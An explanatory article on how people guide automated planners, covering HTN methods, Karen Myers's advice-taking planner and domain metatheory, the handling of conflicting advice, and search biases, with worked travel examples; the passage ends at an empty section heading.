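# How people steer automated planners: advice, biases, constraints and moral rules

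## What an automated planner does and where a person can intervene

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence. Its programs, called planners, work out in advance which actions lead from a given situation to a desired one. Planners have helped to schedule the daily activities of Mars rovers and to organise military logistics. A planner's output is normally correct according to the model it was given, but it may not be the plan its user would have picked. Since the 1990s researchers have built many ways to steer planners toward the plans people want, including advice, biases, constraints, instructions in ordinary language and moral rules. These methods differ a good deal in how much control they give the person.

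### A trip to the park

Suppose someone at home with 20 in cash wants to get to a park 8 kilometres away. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* uses roughly this trip to show how a planner works.

As a planning problem, the trip has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. In the initial state, the person is at home, has 20 and owes nothing. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Riding in a taxi requires a taxi at the door. It moves the rider and taxi to the park and leaves the rider owing 1.50 plus 0.50 per kilometre, which comes to 5.50 for this trip. Paying the driver requires that much cash and clears the debt. The goal is to be at the park owing nothing. One plan is to call a taxi, ride to the park and pay the driver, which leaves the person with 14.50. The descriptions of objects, facts and actions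 make up the domain model, which somebody has to write.

Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, give the standard definition. A planning task Π has four parts, written ⟨A, O, I, G⟩. A holds the state variables, finitely many and each either true or false; O holds the operators, which are the formal descriptions of actions; I is the initial state and G the goal condition. An operator o is a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩. It applies in any state that satisfies pre, and applying it sets the variables in eff to their new values and leaves every other variable alone. A plan is a sequence of operators, each applicable when its turn comes, that starts in I and ends in a state satisfying G. (Cash and distance need numbers, which richer versions of the definition add.)

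The planner finds such a sequence by search. In most states several operators apply, so the state is a choice point, where the planner picks one operator and continues. When it reaches a dead end, it backtracks to an earlier choice point and tries another operator. With ten options at every step, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps, so nearly all the skill in building a planner goes into deciding which options it should try first and which it should skip.

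Much of the research on steering uses hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that an HTN planner looks for actions that accomplish an initial network of tasks, rather than actions that turn the initial state into a goal state. It uses methods, which describe how to break a large task into smaller ones. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) adopts a definition in which a method consists of a head, the task it is relevant for, its preconditions and its subtasks. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only primitive tasks remain, which are actions that someone or something can execute directly.

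For the trip to the park, the task is "travel from home to the park", and there are two methods. The planner first tries travel by foot, which requires the person to be at home and the walk to be at most 4 kilometres. The park is farther than that, so the planner backtracks and tries travel by taxi. It finds that 20 covers the fare and breaks the task into getting a taxi, riding and paying. In another of his examples, Nau sends a traveller from the University of Maryland to a laboratory in Toulouse. The flight method contains two shorter "travel" tasks, one to the airport and one from it, and the planner has to choose a method for each. *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2019), a set of course slides from Linköping University, makes the same point about search, that several methods may fit one task and the planner must choose both the method and its parameters.

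Methods let an author write down how people already do things. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2*, a paper on two well-known HTN planners, likens methods to "standard operating procedures". But an HTN planner cannot return a plan that no method leads to, even if every action in it would work. For example, if whoever wrote the walking method limited it to 4 kilometres, the planner will choose a taxi for an 8-kilometre trip, even for someone happy to walk that far.

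### More plans than anyone can read

The set of all plans for a task is its plan space. Researchers usually cap the length of the plans they count, because plans can contain pointless loops and without a cap there may be infinitely many. Speck and colleagues counted plans for tasks from past planning competitions, allowing plans up to one and a half times a known length. Among the tasks where counting finished, the median task had over a million plans and the largest count was more than 10²¹.

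In *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces*, Gnad, Hecher and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which four blocks on a table must be stacked in a tower. The shortest plan takes six actions, and there are 18,697 plans of twelve actions or fewer. They also studied a real logistics problem from Airbus, whose Beluga cargo planes deliver aircraft parts to a site with cramped storage racks. They found a shortest plan for 31 versions of the problem. When they used two planners to list *all* the shortest plans for each version, one finished on none of the versions and the other on two.

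These counts exaggerate the real choice. One block-stacking plan counts as separate only because it picks up block A and puts it straight back down before building the tower in the usual way. Even so, plenty of real choice remains. *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases* (Myers and Lee, 1999) describes air campaign planning and travel planning as "dense with solutions", so the hard part is finding a plan that suits the user. Amadeus' flight search system considers more than 562,500 itineraries for one query and shows 250, according to the company's *This is your captain speaking. Please fasten your seatbelts for take-off*.

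In some domains, though, finding any plan at all is still difficult, and good planners time out on a large share of competition tasks. Where plans are plentiful, users often have no exact objective that the planner could use to choose the best one. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) describes the meetings, held each Martian night, that set the next day's work for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. Geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists wanted more than the rover had time, energy or memory for, and at first they had no clear idea of what was achievable or how much each goal was worth to them. They worked it out by looking at options. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) reports the same difficulty in a variety of applications.

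### Advice takers and black boxes

The idea of a program that takes advice is about as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, in the paper *Programs with Common Sense*, dated 1959. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky describe the proposed "advice taker" as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, so that a person could tell it facts as well as give it orders.

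In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (1996), Karen Myers, a researcher at SRI International, describes most planners as "stand-alone blackboxes". They take a domain description and some goals and produce a plan, with little influence from the user on the process. Myers thought this was a large part of why so few organisations had adopted them. In *Domain Metatheories* (2000), she writes that people hesitate to hand planning over because they believe experience and creativity matter in complex domains, and because they want to understand how a plan came about, which is easier if they helped make it.

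Most of the money for work on this problem came from the US military. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) reports that the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, a joint programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency and an Air Force laboratory, ran in three phases from 1989 to 1998 and committed about $66 million. It focused on planning for crises that call for military intervention. Its best-known product was DART, a logistics aid that US forces used in Desert Shield and Desert Storm. Tate cites a Department of Commerce report that this deployment repaid thirty years of government spending on AI. That is evidence for the value of planning software in general, but not much evidence that users could direct it. The initiative also covered ways for users to direct planners. Its 1996 volume includes work on mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program share the decisions, and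 *Advisable Planning Systems* (Myers, 1996), which introduced a planner built around taking advice. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, continued to fund Myers's work.

### Where guidance can enter

A person who wants a different plan can intervene at five places. The example of the trip to the park can illustrate all five if we add a bus.

| Place | What the person changes | On the trip to the park |
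|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Which actions and methods exist, and when they apply | Raise the walking limit to 10 kilometres |
| Order of choices | Which option the planner tries first | Try the bus before the taxi |
| Conditions on the whole plan | What the plan must satisfy from start to finish | Arrive with at least 15 in cash |
| Objective | What the planner maximises or minimises | Trade minutes against money at a stated rate |
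| Selection | Which finished plan to keep | Look at a bus plan and a taxi plan and pick one |

Changing the domain model is the most fundamental intervention, and it affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. It is also the easiest to get wrong. Myers points out that a small error or omission can leave a planner unable to find any plan. Gnad and colleagues judged it infeasible to represent all the Airbus engineers' wishes in the planning model. Myers proposes a domain metatheory, a separate layer of labels and rankings over the model, so that a mistake in the labels does not change which plans are legal.

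Reordering the choices is gentler because, as Myers and Lee stress, it leaves the set of possible plans unchanged and only makes the planner reach some of them sooner. This can change the result because most planners stop at the first plan they find. A planner that must find a provably best plan will return an equally good one in any search order, so reordering affects little besides its speed and which of several equally good plans it returns. People can also make the choices themselves. For the Mars rovers, Smith explains, human planners placed activities on a timeline while a program called MAPGEN filled in details and flagged violations. This worked well enough that later missions copied it, though Smith thought it left much of the power of automated planning unused.

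Some requests involve the plan as a whole. Smith's examples include keeping activities A, B and C but doing A before 4pm and B before C. A planner cannot check such a request one action at a time unless it keeps track of the rest of the plan. PDDL 3, a version of the standard input language for planners, can express many of these requests, but Smith found it awkward to use for them and doubted that planners at the time could handle them efficiently.

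To guide a planner through its objective, a person has to supply numbers. In the common "net-benefit" form, each goal carries a reward and each action a cost, and the best plan has the greatest sum of rewards minus costs. This is a poor fit for a rover with limited battery charge, because nobody knows how many watt-hours a measurement of a rock is worth. A person choosing among finished plans doesn't need that number and can compare the plans directly, but the planner has to offer a small set of plans worth comparing. Myers and Lee aimed at sets of two to five, on the grounds that people consider only a few options at a time.

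### Hard constraints and preferences

At several of these places, a person can express the same wish as either a hard constraint or a preference. Every returned plan must satisfy a hard constraint. A preference, or soft constraint, is a condition that the planner tries to satisfy but may break, usually at a stated penalty. In the Airbus problem, the capacity of a rack is a hard constraint because a rack can't hold parts that don't fit. The engineers' wish to put small loads in small racks is a preference.

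If the traveller on the original trip, without the bus, dislikes taxis, the planner can treat that as a hard constraint or as a preference. A hard constraint of "no taxis" leaves no plan, since the park is too far to walk under the model's rules. A preference against taxis still produces the taxi plan. Neither result is obviously better. When the planner returns no plan, the traveller at least learns that something has to change, but when it drops a preference without reporting it, the plan appears to follow the traveller's wishes unless someone checks. Myers built both kinds of enforcement into her planner, and under the strict kind it returned nothing when it could not satisfy all the advice.

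A hard constraint is only as reliable as the program that enforces it, which matters now that large language models (LLMs), models trained on text, write plans directly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several LLMs on 360 newly generated tasks written in a formal planning language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner, with half an hour per task, solved 234. GPT-3.5, a few years older, solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. An LLM comes with no guarantee that its plans are valid or that it will find a plan where one exists, so the researchers ran every plan through a separate validation program and rejected the invalid ones. An LLM also has no explicit list of methods for a user to reorder, so users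 have to give most guidance in the wording of the request and enforce constraints by checking the finished plan.

### Three senses of control

"Control" over a planner can mean that the planner follows the person's guidance, that the guidance changes the plan, or that the resulting plan has the quality the person wanted. Any one of these can easily occur without the others.

Tell the planner to take a taxi to the park, again with no bus, and it obeys perfectly. It would also have taken the taxi without being told, so the instruction moved nothing. How far an instruction moves things can be measured. Speck and colleagues do it by counting what is left to decide. They call a decision still open, a "facet", if some plans include the action in question and others do not, and they define the significance of an instruction as the share of facets it removes:

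significance = (facets before − facets after) / facets before

In the block-stacking example there are 360 facets at the start. Requiring the planner to pick up block A first leaves 242, a significance of about 0.33. Forbidding it to put block C down at step seven leaves 358, a significance of under 0.01. The first instruction is about sixty times as strong as the second, which a user could not guess from reading them.

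Myers and Lee compare the plans themselves. They score each plan on k criteria, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and take the ordinary straight-line distance between the scores:

Dist(P₁, P₂) = √ Σᵢ (Evalᵢ(P₁) − Evalᵢ(P₂))²

If the distance between two plans is measured only by cost and duration, it is zero for plans that match on both, even if they differ in every step. This is probably right for a traveller who cares about nothing else.

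A planner can follow a person's guidance, and change its plan a great deal, without giving the person what they wanted. For example, a traveller asks for a cheap trip, and the planner picks a bus because its model ranks buses as the most affordable transport on land. But the bus takes so long that the traveller needs a night in a hotel, and the trip costs more than a taxi would have. Detecting this requires a measure separate from the guidance. In their experiments, Myers and Lee steered the planner by coarse rankings such as affordability and comfort, then scored the finished plans in dollars, hours and kilometres.

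## Labelling a domain and giving the planner advice

Rankings such as affordability and comfort belong to the domain metatheory, the layer of labels that Myers placed over the domain model. She first used such labels as a vocabulary for advice. Advice is a user's instruction about how the planner should carry out tasks or which objects it should use, such as "don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart".

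Her advice-taking program, the Advisable Planner, is a module on top of SIPE-2, an HTN planner that people had applied to oil spills, construction work and military operations. Some planners of the 1990s already let users pick operators and objects by hand as the plan took shape. In *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, a final report to DARPA on planning software for air commanders, Myers (2000) judged this too fine-grained for most people. The air campaign plans in that project went through 17 levels of refinement and had several thousand nodes, and few commanders would want to settle each one. With advice, the user gives a few general instructions and the program works out the rest. *Brainstormer* describes an earlier planner that took advice on managing terrorist crises.

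### Features, roles and measures

Myers uses a travel domain from a Stanford undergraduate thesis by M. A. Mayer. As in most HTN models, several operators can fit the same task. For example, a person can get from one city to another by air, land or water, and the model represents these options only as operators with different preconditions and subtasks. It has no way to record which of their differences a traveller would care about.

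A feature is a label for such a difference. The operator for flying has the feature Air, the one for driving has Land and the one for sailing has Water. These features make up a feature category, Transport-Media. In some categories an operator can have at most one feature, as in Transit-Ownership, where transport is either Public or Private. Other categories, such as Transport-Media, allow more than one, so an operator for a trip that combines a flight with a drive has both Air and Land. Features and categories can also form a hierarchy, as tasks do.

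Roles serve a similar purpose for objects. An operator contains variables, placeholders that the planner fills with particular objects. In Myers's example, the flight operator has variables named location.1, location.2 and airline.1. Their roles are Origin, Destination and Carrier, which describe the capacity in which each object is used. The operator for sea travel has the same roles, but its Carrier is a variable named cruise-ship.1. A user can therefore give an instruction about the carrier without knowing about either variable.

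The remaining part of the metatheory consists of measures, which rank the features in a category by some criterion. These are some of the rankings in the travel domain:

| Category | Measure | Ranking, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Transport-Media | Affordability | Water, air, land |
| Transport-Media | Time efficiency | Water, land, air |
| Land-Transport-Mode | Affordability | Limousine, train, car, taxi, shuttle, bus |
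| Land-Transport-Mode | Time efficiency | Bus, shuttle, car, limousine, taxi, train |
| Land-Transport-Mode | Comfort | Bus, shuttle, taxi, train, car, limousine |
| Transit-Ownership | Affordability | Private, public |
| Transit-Ownership | Comfort | Public, private |

Measures can also rank individual objects. For affordability, Myers defines five values, from least to most affordable: Extravagant, Expensive, Moderate, Inexpensive and Cheap. The Ritz is Extravagant and Motel 6 is Cheap, so Motel 6 ranks higher. An object need not have a value, and a ranking can leave some pairs of objects unordered.

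The rankings are crude. This metatheory always ranks a taxi as more affordable than a car, which may be true for a short trip from the airport but is surely false for a week's tour. Designing a metatheory is a matter of modelling, like designing the domain itself, and Myers does not claim that there is a correct one. Different users will want different labels. She suggests that affordability might matter in a system for students but not in one for senior executives. The rankings play no part in advice, which uses only features and roles. Myers had not yet tried to build measures into advice, and used them instead to compute biases.

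Features, unlike preconditions, do not affect which plans are legal. Riding in a taxi requires a taxi at the door, but the label Land on the same operator restricts nothing. If someone deleted every label in the metatheory, or attached them at random, the same plans would be legal. Labels affect planning only when a user gives advice that refers to them. That advice lasts for one planning session, so one user's advice to travel by land does not stop another user of the same domain model from flying.

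### Role advice and method advice

Myers divides advice into two types, each with a template. Role advice concerns which objects the planner uses:

use / don't use ⟨object⟩ in ⟨role⟩ for ⟨context activity⟩

Method advice concerns how the planner goes about a task:

use / don't use ⟨advised activity⟩ for ⟨context activity⟩

An activity is an abstract description of a kind of task, in terms of features and of the objects that fill its roles. The context activity fixes when the advice applies. One of Myers's examples of role advice is "Stay in 3-star ensuite hotels while vacationing in Scotland", which comes apart like this:

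| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Use or don't use | Use |
| Object | Any member of the class 3-star-hotel that has en suite facilities |
| Role | Accommodation |
| Context activity | Tasks with the feature Vacation and with Scotland in the role Location |

The object in role advice can be a named individual, such as a particular hotel, or a description like this one. Role advice can also prohibit an object, as in "Layovers longer than 90 minutes are unacceptable for domestic flights."

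Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, wrote activities more formally. They were adapting the metatheory to software agents, programs that choose their actions as events unfold, but the notation suits planners just as well. An activity specification has four parts:

α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

F⁺ is the set of features an operator must have, F⁻ is the set it must not have, R is a list of roles, and φ is a formula that the objects in those roles must satisfy. The context of the Scottish advice is ⟨{Vacation}, ∅, {Location}, Location = Scotland⟩.

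Method advice needs two activities, one for the context and one for the advised approach. For the ban on short flights, the context could be ⟨{Transport}, ∅, {Origin, Destination}, distance(Origin, Destination) < 200⟩, with a further condition that both places are cities. The advised activity is ⟨{Air}, ∅, ∅, true⟩, and the template begins with "don't use". Myers also gives a positive example: "Find a package bike tour starting in Athens for the vacation in Greece." Its advised activity has the features Bike and Package, with Athens in the role Start-Location.

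In an HTN plan, an activity covers a task and everything beneath it, which Myers calls a plan "wedge". The operator at the top of the wedge must have the activity's features, and the choices below it must respect the conditions on roles. Advice about a holiday in Scotland can therefore govern the choice of hotel in a subtask several levels down, even if that subtask contains no reference to holidays.

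The translation is literal and can lose some of what the user meant. For example, a traveller might go to Edinburgh for a conference and stay on for the weekend. If the model classifies the whole trip as business, no task in it has the feature Vacation, so the advice about hotels never applies. The traveller may well have wanted the en suite room on the conference nights too.

Advice of this kind describes the plan. Myers also intended to support advice about the planning process, such as how much detail to work out for one sector, or whether to wait for new intelligence before planning flights there. The military programme that would have funded this work ended early, before the year she had scheduled it for.

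### Strict enforcement

The simplest way to act on advice is to treat every piece of it as a hard constraint, which Myers calls strict enforcement. While building the plan, the planner adds these constraints to its choices of which operator to use for a task and which object to put in a variable, rather than checking the plan afterwards.

Suppose a tour of Britain includes a leg from Glasgow to Edinburgh, and the model has three operators for it: a flight with the features Air and Public, a train with Land and Public, and a drive with Land and Private. The user has banned flights between cities less than 200 miles apart. The planner compares the leg with the context of that advice and finds a match, since the cities are about 40 miles apart. It discards the flight and chooses between the train and the drive as usual. A later leg from Edinburgh to London is over 300 miles, so the context doesn't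 match and all three operators stay available. When the planner picks a hotel in Edinburgh, the role advice limits the candidates for that variable to three-star hotels with en suite rooms. If the planner reaches a dead end, it backtracks as usual, but never to an option the advice has excluded.

In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, Myers gave the advice language a formal semantics that defines when a plan satisfies a piece of advice. She also gave a sound and complete HTN-style algorithm for finding such plans. Any plan it returns satisfies the advice (soundness), and if some legal plan satisfies the advice, the algorithm can find one (completeness). Without these guarantees, a planner might ignore advice that was hard to satisfy, or report failure only because of a bad early choice.

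Both guarantees are relative to the model and its labels, so a plan satisfies the ban on short flights if none of its short legs uses an operator labelled Air. Neither ensures a good plan, so with the flight ruled out, the planner may return a plan to drive from Glasgow to Edinburgh when the train would have been cheaper and quicker. Completeness doesn't limit how long the search takes. The guarantees also apply to an algorithm, but the working program runs on SIPE-2, which uses heuristics to keep large problems manageable. If those heuristics discard an option that would have worked, the program can miss a plan that the algorithm would find.

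Myers's report to DARPA describes a demonstration in which advice changed the plan. In the scenario, a commander fighting a war on a fictional island wanted to protect friendly sites and win control of the air. The initial plan was defensive. It put a line of fighter patrols along the whole border and sent special forces against two isolated radar sites, which saved striking power for one key sector. Another plan attacked enemy runways instead. It used up sorties that could have supported the ground troops, but it left the enemy with less flexibility, and in the scenario the user judged it less risky and chose it. Users could request different strategies like these by giving different advice. Myers reports that in a similar demonstration on the same island, the system produced a complete plan in less than a minute. Both demonstrations were prepared in advance, so they are good evidence that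 the mechanism worked on plans with thousands of nodes, but weak evidence about how often a real commander would get the plan he had in mind.

Users rarely get their advice right the first time. In early versions of the Advisable Planner, any change to the advice meant generating the entire plan again, and the parts the user liked could be lost. Myers and her colleagues later let users add or withdraw a single instruction, after which the planner makes the smallest set of changes that brings the plan into line with the revised advice. This also works on a plan already under way. I suspect this mattered more to users than the completeness result did, because it let them find out what an instruction does by trying it.

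### When the advice conflicts

A person who gives several instructions can easily ask for a combination that no plan can satisfy, without noticing. Strict enforcement then returns no plan and doesn't show which instructions clashed. Myers (2000) proposed two alternatives, soft enforcement and local maxima search, in *Planning with Conflicting Advice*.

Here is a small case in which they behave differently. Someone is going to a music festival in a Highland village and gives the planner four instructions:

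- A: stay in a three-star hotel with en suite rooms
- B: stay within five miles of the festival
- C: don't drive
- D: take the train to Scotland

The only hotel that satisfies A is 30 miles from the village, and no bus or train goes near it. So A is incompatible with B and with C. D doesn't conflict with any of the others. The best the planner can do is to satisfy B, C and D and give up A.

With soft enforcement, the planner prefers options that agree with the advice but disregards any advice that leads to a conflict. When it chooses a hotel, it can satisfy A or B but not both, and it has no reason at that point to favour either. Suppose it picks the three-star hotel. When it later has to get the traveller from the hotel to the festival, only driving will work, so it disregards C as well. The finished plan satisfies two instructions, A and D, when it could have satisfied three. Myers describes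 the method as fast but suboptimal, and one way this can happen is that an early choice that looks no worse than the alternative rules out more advice later.

Local maxima search tests subsets of the advice, using strict enforcement to find out whether any plan satisfies every instruction in a subset. With four instructions, a planner could try all 16 subsets. But n instructions have 2ⁿ subsets, so twenty have more than a million, and each test is a planning problem in its own right. The search therefore moves from one satisfiable subset to a better one nearby until it reaches a local maximum, which is a subset that no small change improves. If a small change means adding one instruction, then {A, D} is a local maximum, because adding either B or C makes it unsatisfiable. To reach {B, C, D}, the search has to drop A and start again from another subset. With more time it can make more such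 attempts, which fits Myers's finding that its results keep improving as it runs.

The choice between the methods depends mostly on how long the user can wait. Local maxima search also has the advantage of testing explicit sets of instructions. Once it has found that B, C and D work together and that A fits with neither B nor C, the planner can tell the traveller that the en suite bathroom is the obstacle. After soft enforcement, the traveller needs at least a list of the instructions the planner ignored.

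Counting instructions also assumes that they matter equally. Someone who can't do without a private bathroom would rather have A and D than the other three. Myers and Morley dealt with this by giving each instruction a priority. Their agents controlled trucks and helicopters in a simulated disaster relief operation, and in the original design the supervisor's rules worked as a filter, removing every option that broke a rule. Two contradictory rules removed everything. In the new design the agent scores each option p by the rules it satisfies and violates:

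GRanking(p) = (sum of the priorities of rules p satisfies) − (sum of the priorities of rules p violates)

Myers and Morley also widened the set of options. Under the filter, an agent whose vehicle was busy couldn't respond to an emergency at once, even if the rules recommended it, because an immediate response required a free vehicle. The new design lets the agent free the vehicle by pausing or abandoning its current task, but only if that task is not nearly finished, the new task has at least as high a priority, and some rule in force recommends the response.

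As an example of the scoring, suppose a supervisor gives two rules. The first, with priority 5, is to take on large medical emergencies at once, so it requires the feature Adopt and prohibits Delay. The second, with priority 3, is not to delay the current task, so it prohibits DelayCurrent. A large emergency then comes in while the truck is busy. The options and labels below come from Myers and Morley.

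| Option | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the current task and respond | Adopt, DropCurrent | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Pause the current task and respond | Adopt, DelayCurrent | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Queue the emergency for later | Adopt, Delay | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Ignore the emergency | Ignore | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The supervisor wanted to protect the current task, but the agent abandons it. The rule prohibits only delaying a task, and abandoning one has a separate label. The arithmetic and the labels are correct. The supervisor would have had to know the vocabulary well enough to prohibit both.

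This scheme handles direct conflicts, in which rules recommend incompatible responses to the same decision. Rules can also conflict indirectly, when each recommendation would work alone but the resulting activities later compete for the same resource. Myers and Morley did not address indirect conflicts because they are hard to detect in advance. Impossible requests are also a problem in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, in which Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005) applied advice to a software assistant. The tasks a user delegates to the assistant may be inconsistent or infeasible even before the user gives any advice about how to do them.

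### The cost of labels and the effect of errors

Domain models already take a lot of work to build and maintain, and they tend to grow. Someone also has to write the metatheory, so Myers asks whether adding another layer of knowledge is practical. She argues that the layer is essential if people are to use planners at all, and that several things limit the work it requires.

One argument is that the labels ought to be a by-product of careful modelling. Anyone who writes three operators for the same task presumably knows how they differ, and a modelling tool could require them to record the difference as a feature. This seems right for features but is less convincing for measures, where the author has to rank the features by every criterion that users may care about. The part of the travel metatheory that Myers prints has 19 features in six categories, with 14 rankings. That is not much work,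 but travel is a small domain that everybody understands.

A little evidence comes from a bigger domain. When Myers and her colleagues moved their air campaign system from one fictional war to another, rewriting its knowledge bases took four to five person-days, most of it spent grouping targets into networks. To their surprise, the operators needed no changes, even though they had been written for a campaign over a large land mass and the new war was on a small island. Features attach to operators, so most of the labels should have carried over too. The form in which users entered advice did need new geography and a larger grammar. But all this was the work of moving a finished system, so it is little guide to how much work it took to write the labels originally.

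Myers's main reply is that mistakes in a metatheory do less harm than mistakes in a domain model, because they don't change which plans are legal. If features are missing, she writes, the planner may fail to find the plans that best satisfy the advice, but it will still return some plan whenever the underlying problem has one.

That last promise holds only if the planner may set advice aside. Under strict enforcement, a missing label can leave a solvable problem without a plan. For example, if the only flight to a Greek island is a charter, and whoever wrote the charter operator forgot to label it Air, a traveller who insists on flying gets no plan. The traveller can withdraw that instruction and get a plan, perhaps even one that uses the charter flight. A user cannot withdraw a faulty precondition in the same way, so Myers's comparison still holds on this point.

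It is a comparison of how likely the planner is to find a plan, however, and the purpose of the labels is to give people control. The same omission has very different effects depending on the instruction:

| Instruction | Missing label | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| "Fly to the island" | Air, on the charter flight | Passes over the charter, and returns a different flight or no plan |
| "Don't fly to the island" | Air, on the charter flight | May book the charter, and counts the advice as satisfied |
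| "Stay in 3-star hotels while vacationing in Scotland" | Vacation, on the holiday task | Never applies the advice, and picks any hotel |

The traveller who asked to fly has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, but the one who asked not to fly gets a complete, legal plan that includes a flight, and the planner detects no fault in it. The soundness theorem doesn't prevent this, because it defines satisfaction in terms of the labels and so still holds for this plan. The hotel case is much the same. Myers and Morley point out that under their filter a rule is trivially satisfied when its context doesn't match the current situation, and a missing label can cause that mismatch.

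So the errors that affect planning least can be the ones that most weaken the user's control, particularly when the user is trying to rule something out. A wrong label is no better than a missing one. Some labels are also debatable. If the domain author counts taxis as Public, a traveller who bans public transport to avoid crowds loses taxis as well.

The author's choice of categories also limits what anyone can ask for. The printed part of the travel metatheory has no feature for overnight journeys. If the full version lacks one too, a traveller who hates sleeping on trains can't use a feature to ban sleepers, and would have to ban all trains or hope that a condition on departure times is enough. Myers expects users to share responsibility for the quality of the knowledge, and notes that when the planner finds no plan, working through the problem with the user may expose the fault. That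 helps with failures people can see. To catch other failures, a modelling tool could reject any transport operator that has no label from Transport-Media. This would have caught the unlabelled charter flight, but not one labelled Land. The planner could also list the operators that each instruction has ruled out, so a traveller who expected to see the charter on that list would know something was missing. A summary of the finished plan is less helpful if it is based on the same metatheory, as Myers proposed, because it would describe the trip to the island as free of air travel.

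## Biasing the search toward a chosen region

A traveller who wants a cheap trip may have no opinion about buses and shuttles. Advice is a clumsy way to express that wish because it refers to features and roles, so the traveller would have to work out which of them are cheap. The measures in the metatheory already contain that information, and Myers and Lee used them to build biases. A bias consists of a measure and an interval on it, such as the upper half of affordability. When the planner has several options, it tries those inside the interval first.

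Travellers usually care about more than one quality, so Myers and Lee group biases, one for each measure, into a "region", such as "high affordability and low comfort". The word also refers to the part of the plan space that the biases aim at. A planner can follow every bias in a region and still return a plan outside that part of the space.

The method was designed mainly to give users a small set of different plans to choose from, without making them manage the search. Users can also use it to get a particular kind of plan.

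### From measures to regions

The algorithm takes as input the number of plans, n, and a list of measures. The user chooses the measures and so decides in what respects the plans should differ. Myers suggests, for instance, that a budget traveller might want to see a range of costs, while a business traveller might care more about time in transit.

The program first maps each measure onto a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The mapping must keep the values in order. With even spacing, the six kinds of land transport score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on affordability, from the limousine to the bus. The five affordability values for objects are then 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the Ritz at 0 and Motel 6 at 1.

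Next, the program divides each measure into n equal intervals. For two plans, it splits affordability and comfort each into a lower and an upper half. It then randomly assigns one interval of each measure to each region. With two plans and two measures, either one region is cheap and uncomfortable and the other is expensive and comfortable, or one is cheap and comfortable and the other is expensive and uncomfortable. The planner runs once for each region.

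For five plans and three measures, the program divides each measure's range into five equal intervals, which allow 5³ = 125 combinations. It runs the planner on only five of them, chosen so that each interval of each measure appears exactly once. According to Myers and Lee, creating the regions takes almost no computation.

The deal is random because some measures are correlated. In the travel metatheory, affordability and comfort are close to opposites. From worst to best, accommodation runs hotel, motel, camp on affordability and camp, motel, hotel on comfort. For land transport, the comfort ranking reverses the affordability ranking, except that the car and the train are swapped. A program that always paired the top of one measure with the top of the other would repeatedly search for trips that are both cheap and comfortable, and the domain has hardly any. Affordability and time efficiency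 are related less consistently. A regional holiday ranks best on both, but the bus is the most affordable form of land transport and also the slowest. Random dealing can still produce awkward pairings, but not every time. Myers and Lee suggest that a more sophisticated program could use known correlations.

Some measures have too few values to divide this way. Transport, for example, is either public or private, so cutting its ranking into five intervals cannot produce five different instructions, and several regions could be the same in practice. The program therefore merges all measures with fewer than n values into one artificial measure, whose values are all their combinations, and divides that into intervals instead.

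### Scoring the options

Biases affect the choice of an operator for a task and the choice of an object for a variable. For each bias, an option gets one of these scores:

- 1 if it lies inside the interval
- −d if it lies outside, where d is its distance from the interval
- 0 if the measure does not apply to it

The score for a region is the sum over its biases:

Score(option, region) = Σ score(option, bias), over every bias in the region

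The planner tries the highest-scoring option first, breaks ties at random, and moves to the next option in the ranking when it has to backtrack.

The table uses the land-transport rankings as an example. It is based on even spacing and two plans, so each measure is split at 0.5. The last four columns give the total score in each of the four possible regions.

| Transport | Affordability | Comfort | Cheap, uncomfortable | Expensive, comfortable | Cheap, comfortable | Expensive, uncomfortable |
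|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuttle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Taxi | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Train | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Limousine | 0 | 1.0 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the chosen region is cheap and uncomfortable, the bus, the shuttle and the taxi lie inside both intervals and score 2. The car is 0.1 below the affordability interval and 0.3 above the comfort interval, so it scores −0.4. The train is 0.3 outside the affordability interval and 0.1 outside the comfort interval, so it also scores −0.4. The limousine is 0.5 outside each interval and scores −1. The planner picks one of the top three at random.

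No land transport in the model falls in the cheap and comfortable region, so nothing scores 2. The taxi is affordable enough but misses the comfort interval by 0.1, and the car is comfortable enough but misses the affordability interval by 0.1. They tie at 0.9, so the choice between them is random. The user gets one of these near misses, with no warning that the region is empty.

An operator usually has features in several categories, and the program averages the operator's scores across the categories where the measure applies. Suppose the operator for taking a taxi has the labels Land, Taxi, Private and Solo, where Solo means that the passenger does not share the vehicle. For the upper half of affordability, Land and Taxi each score 1, but Private and Solo rank at the bottom of their categories and score −0.5 each. The average is 0.25. Labelling taxis as Public instead of Private in the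 metatheory would raise the average to 0.625, even though the fare would be the same.

### Some effects of the scoring rule

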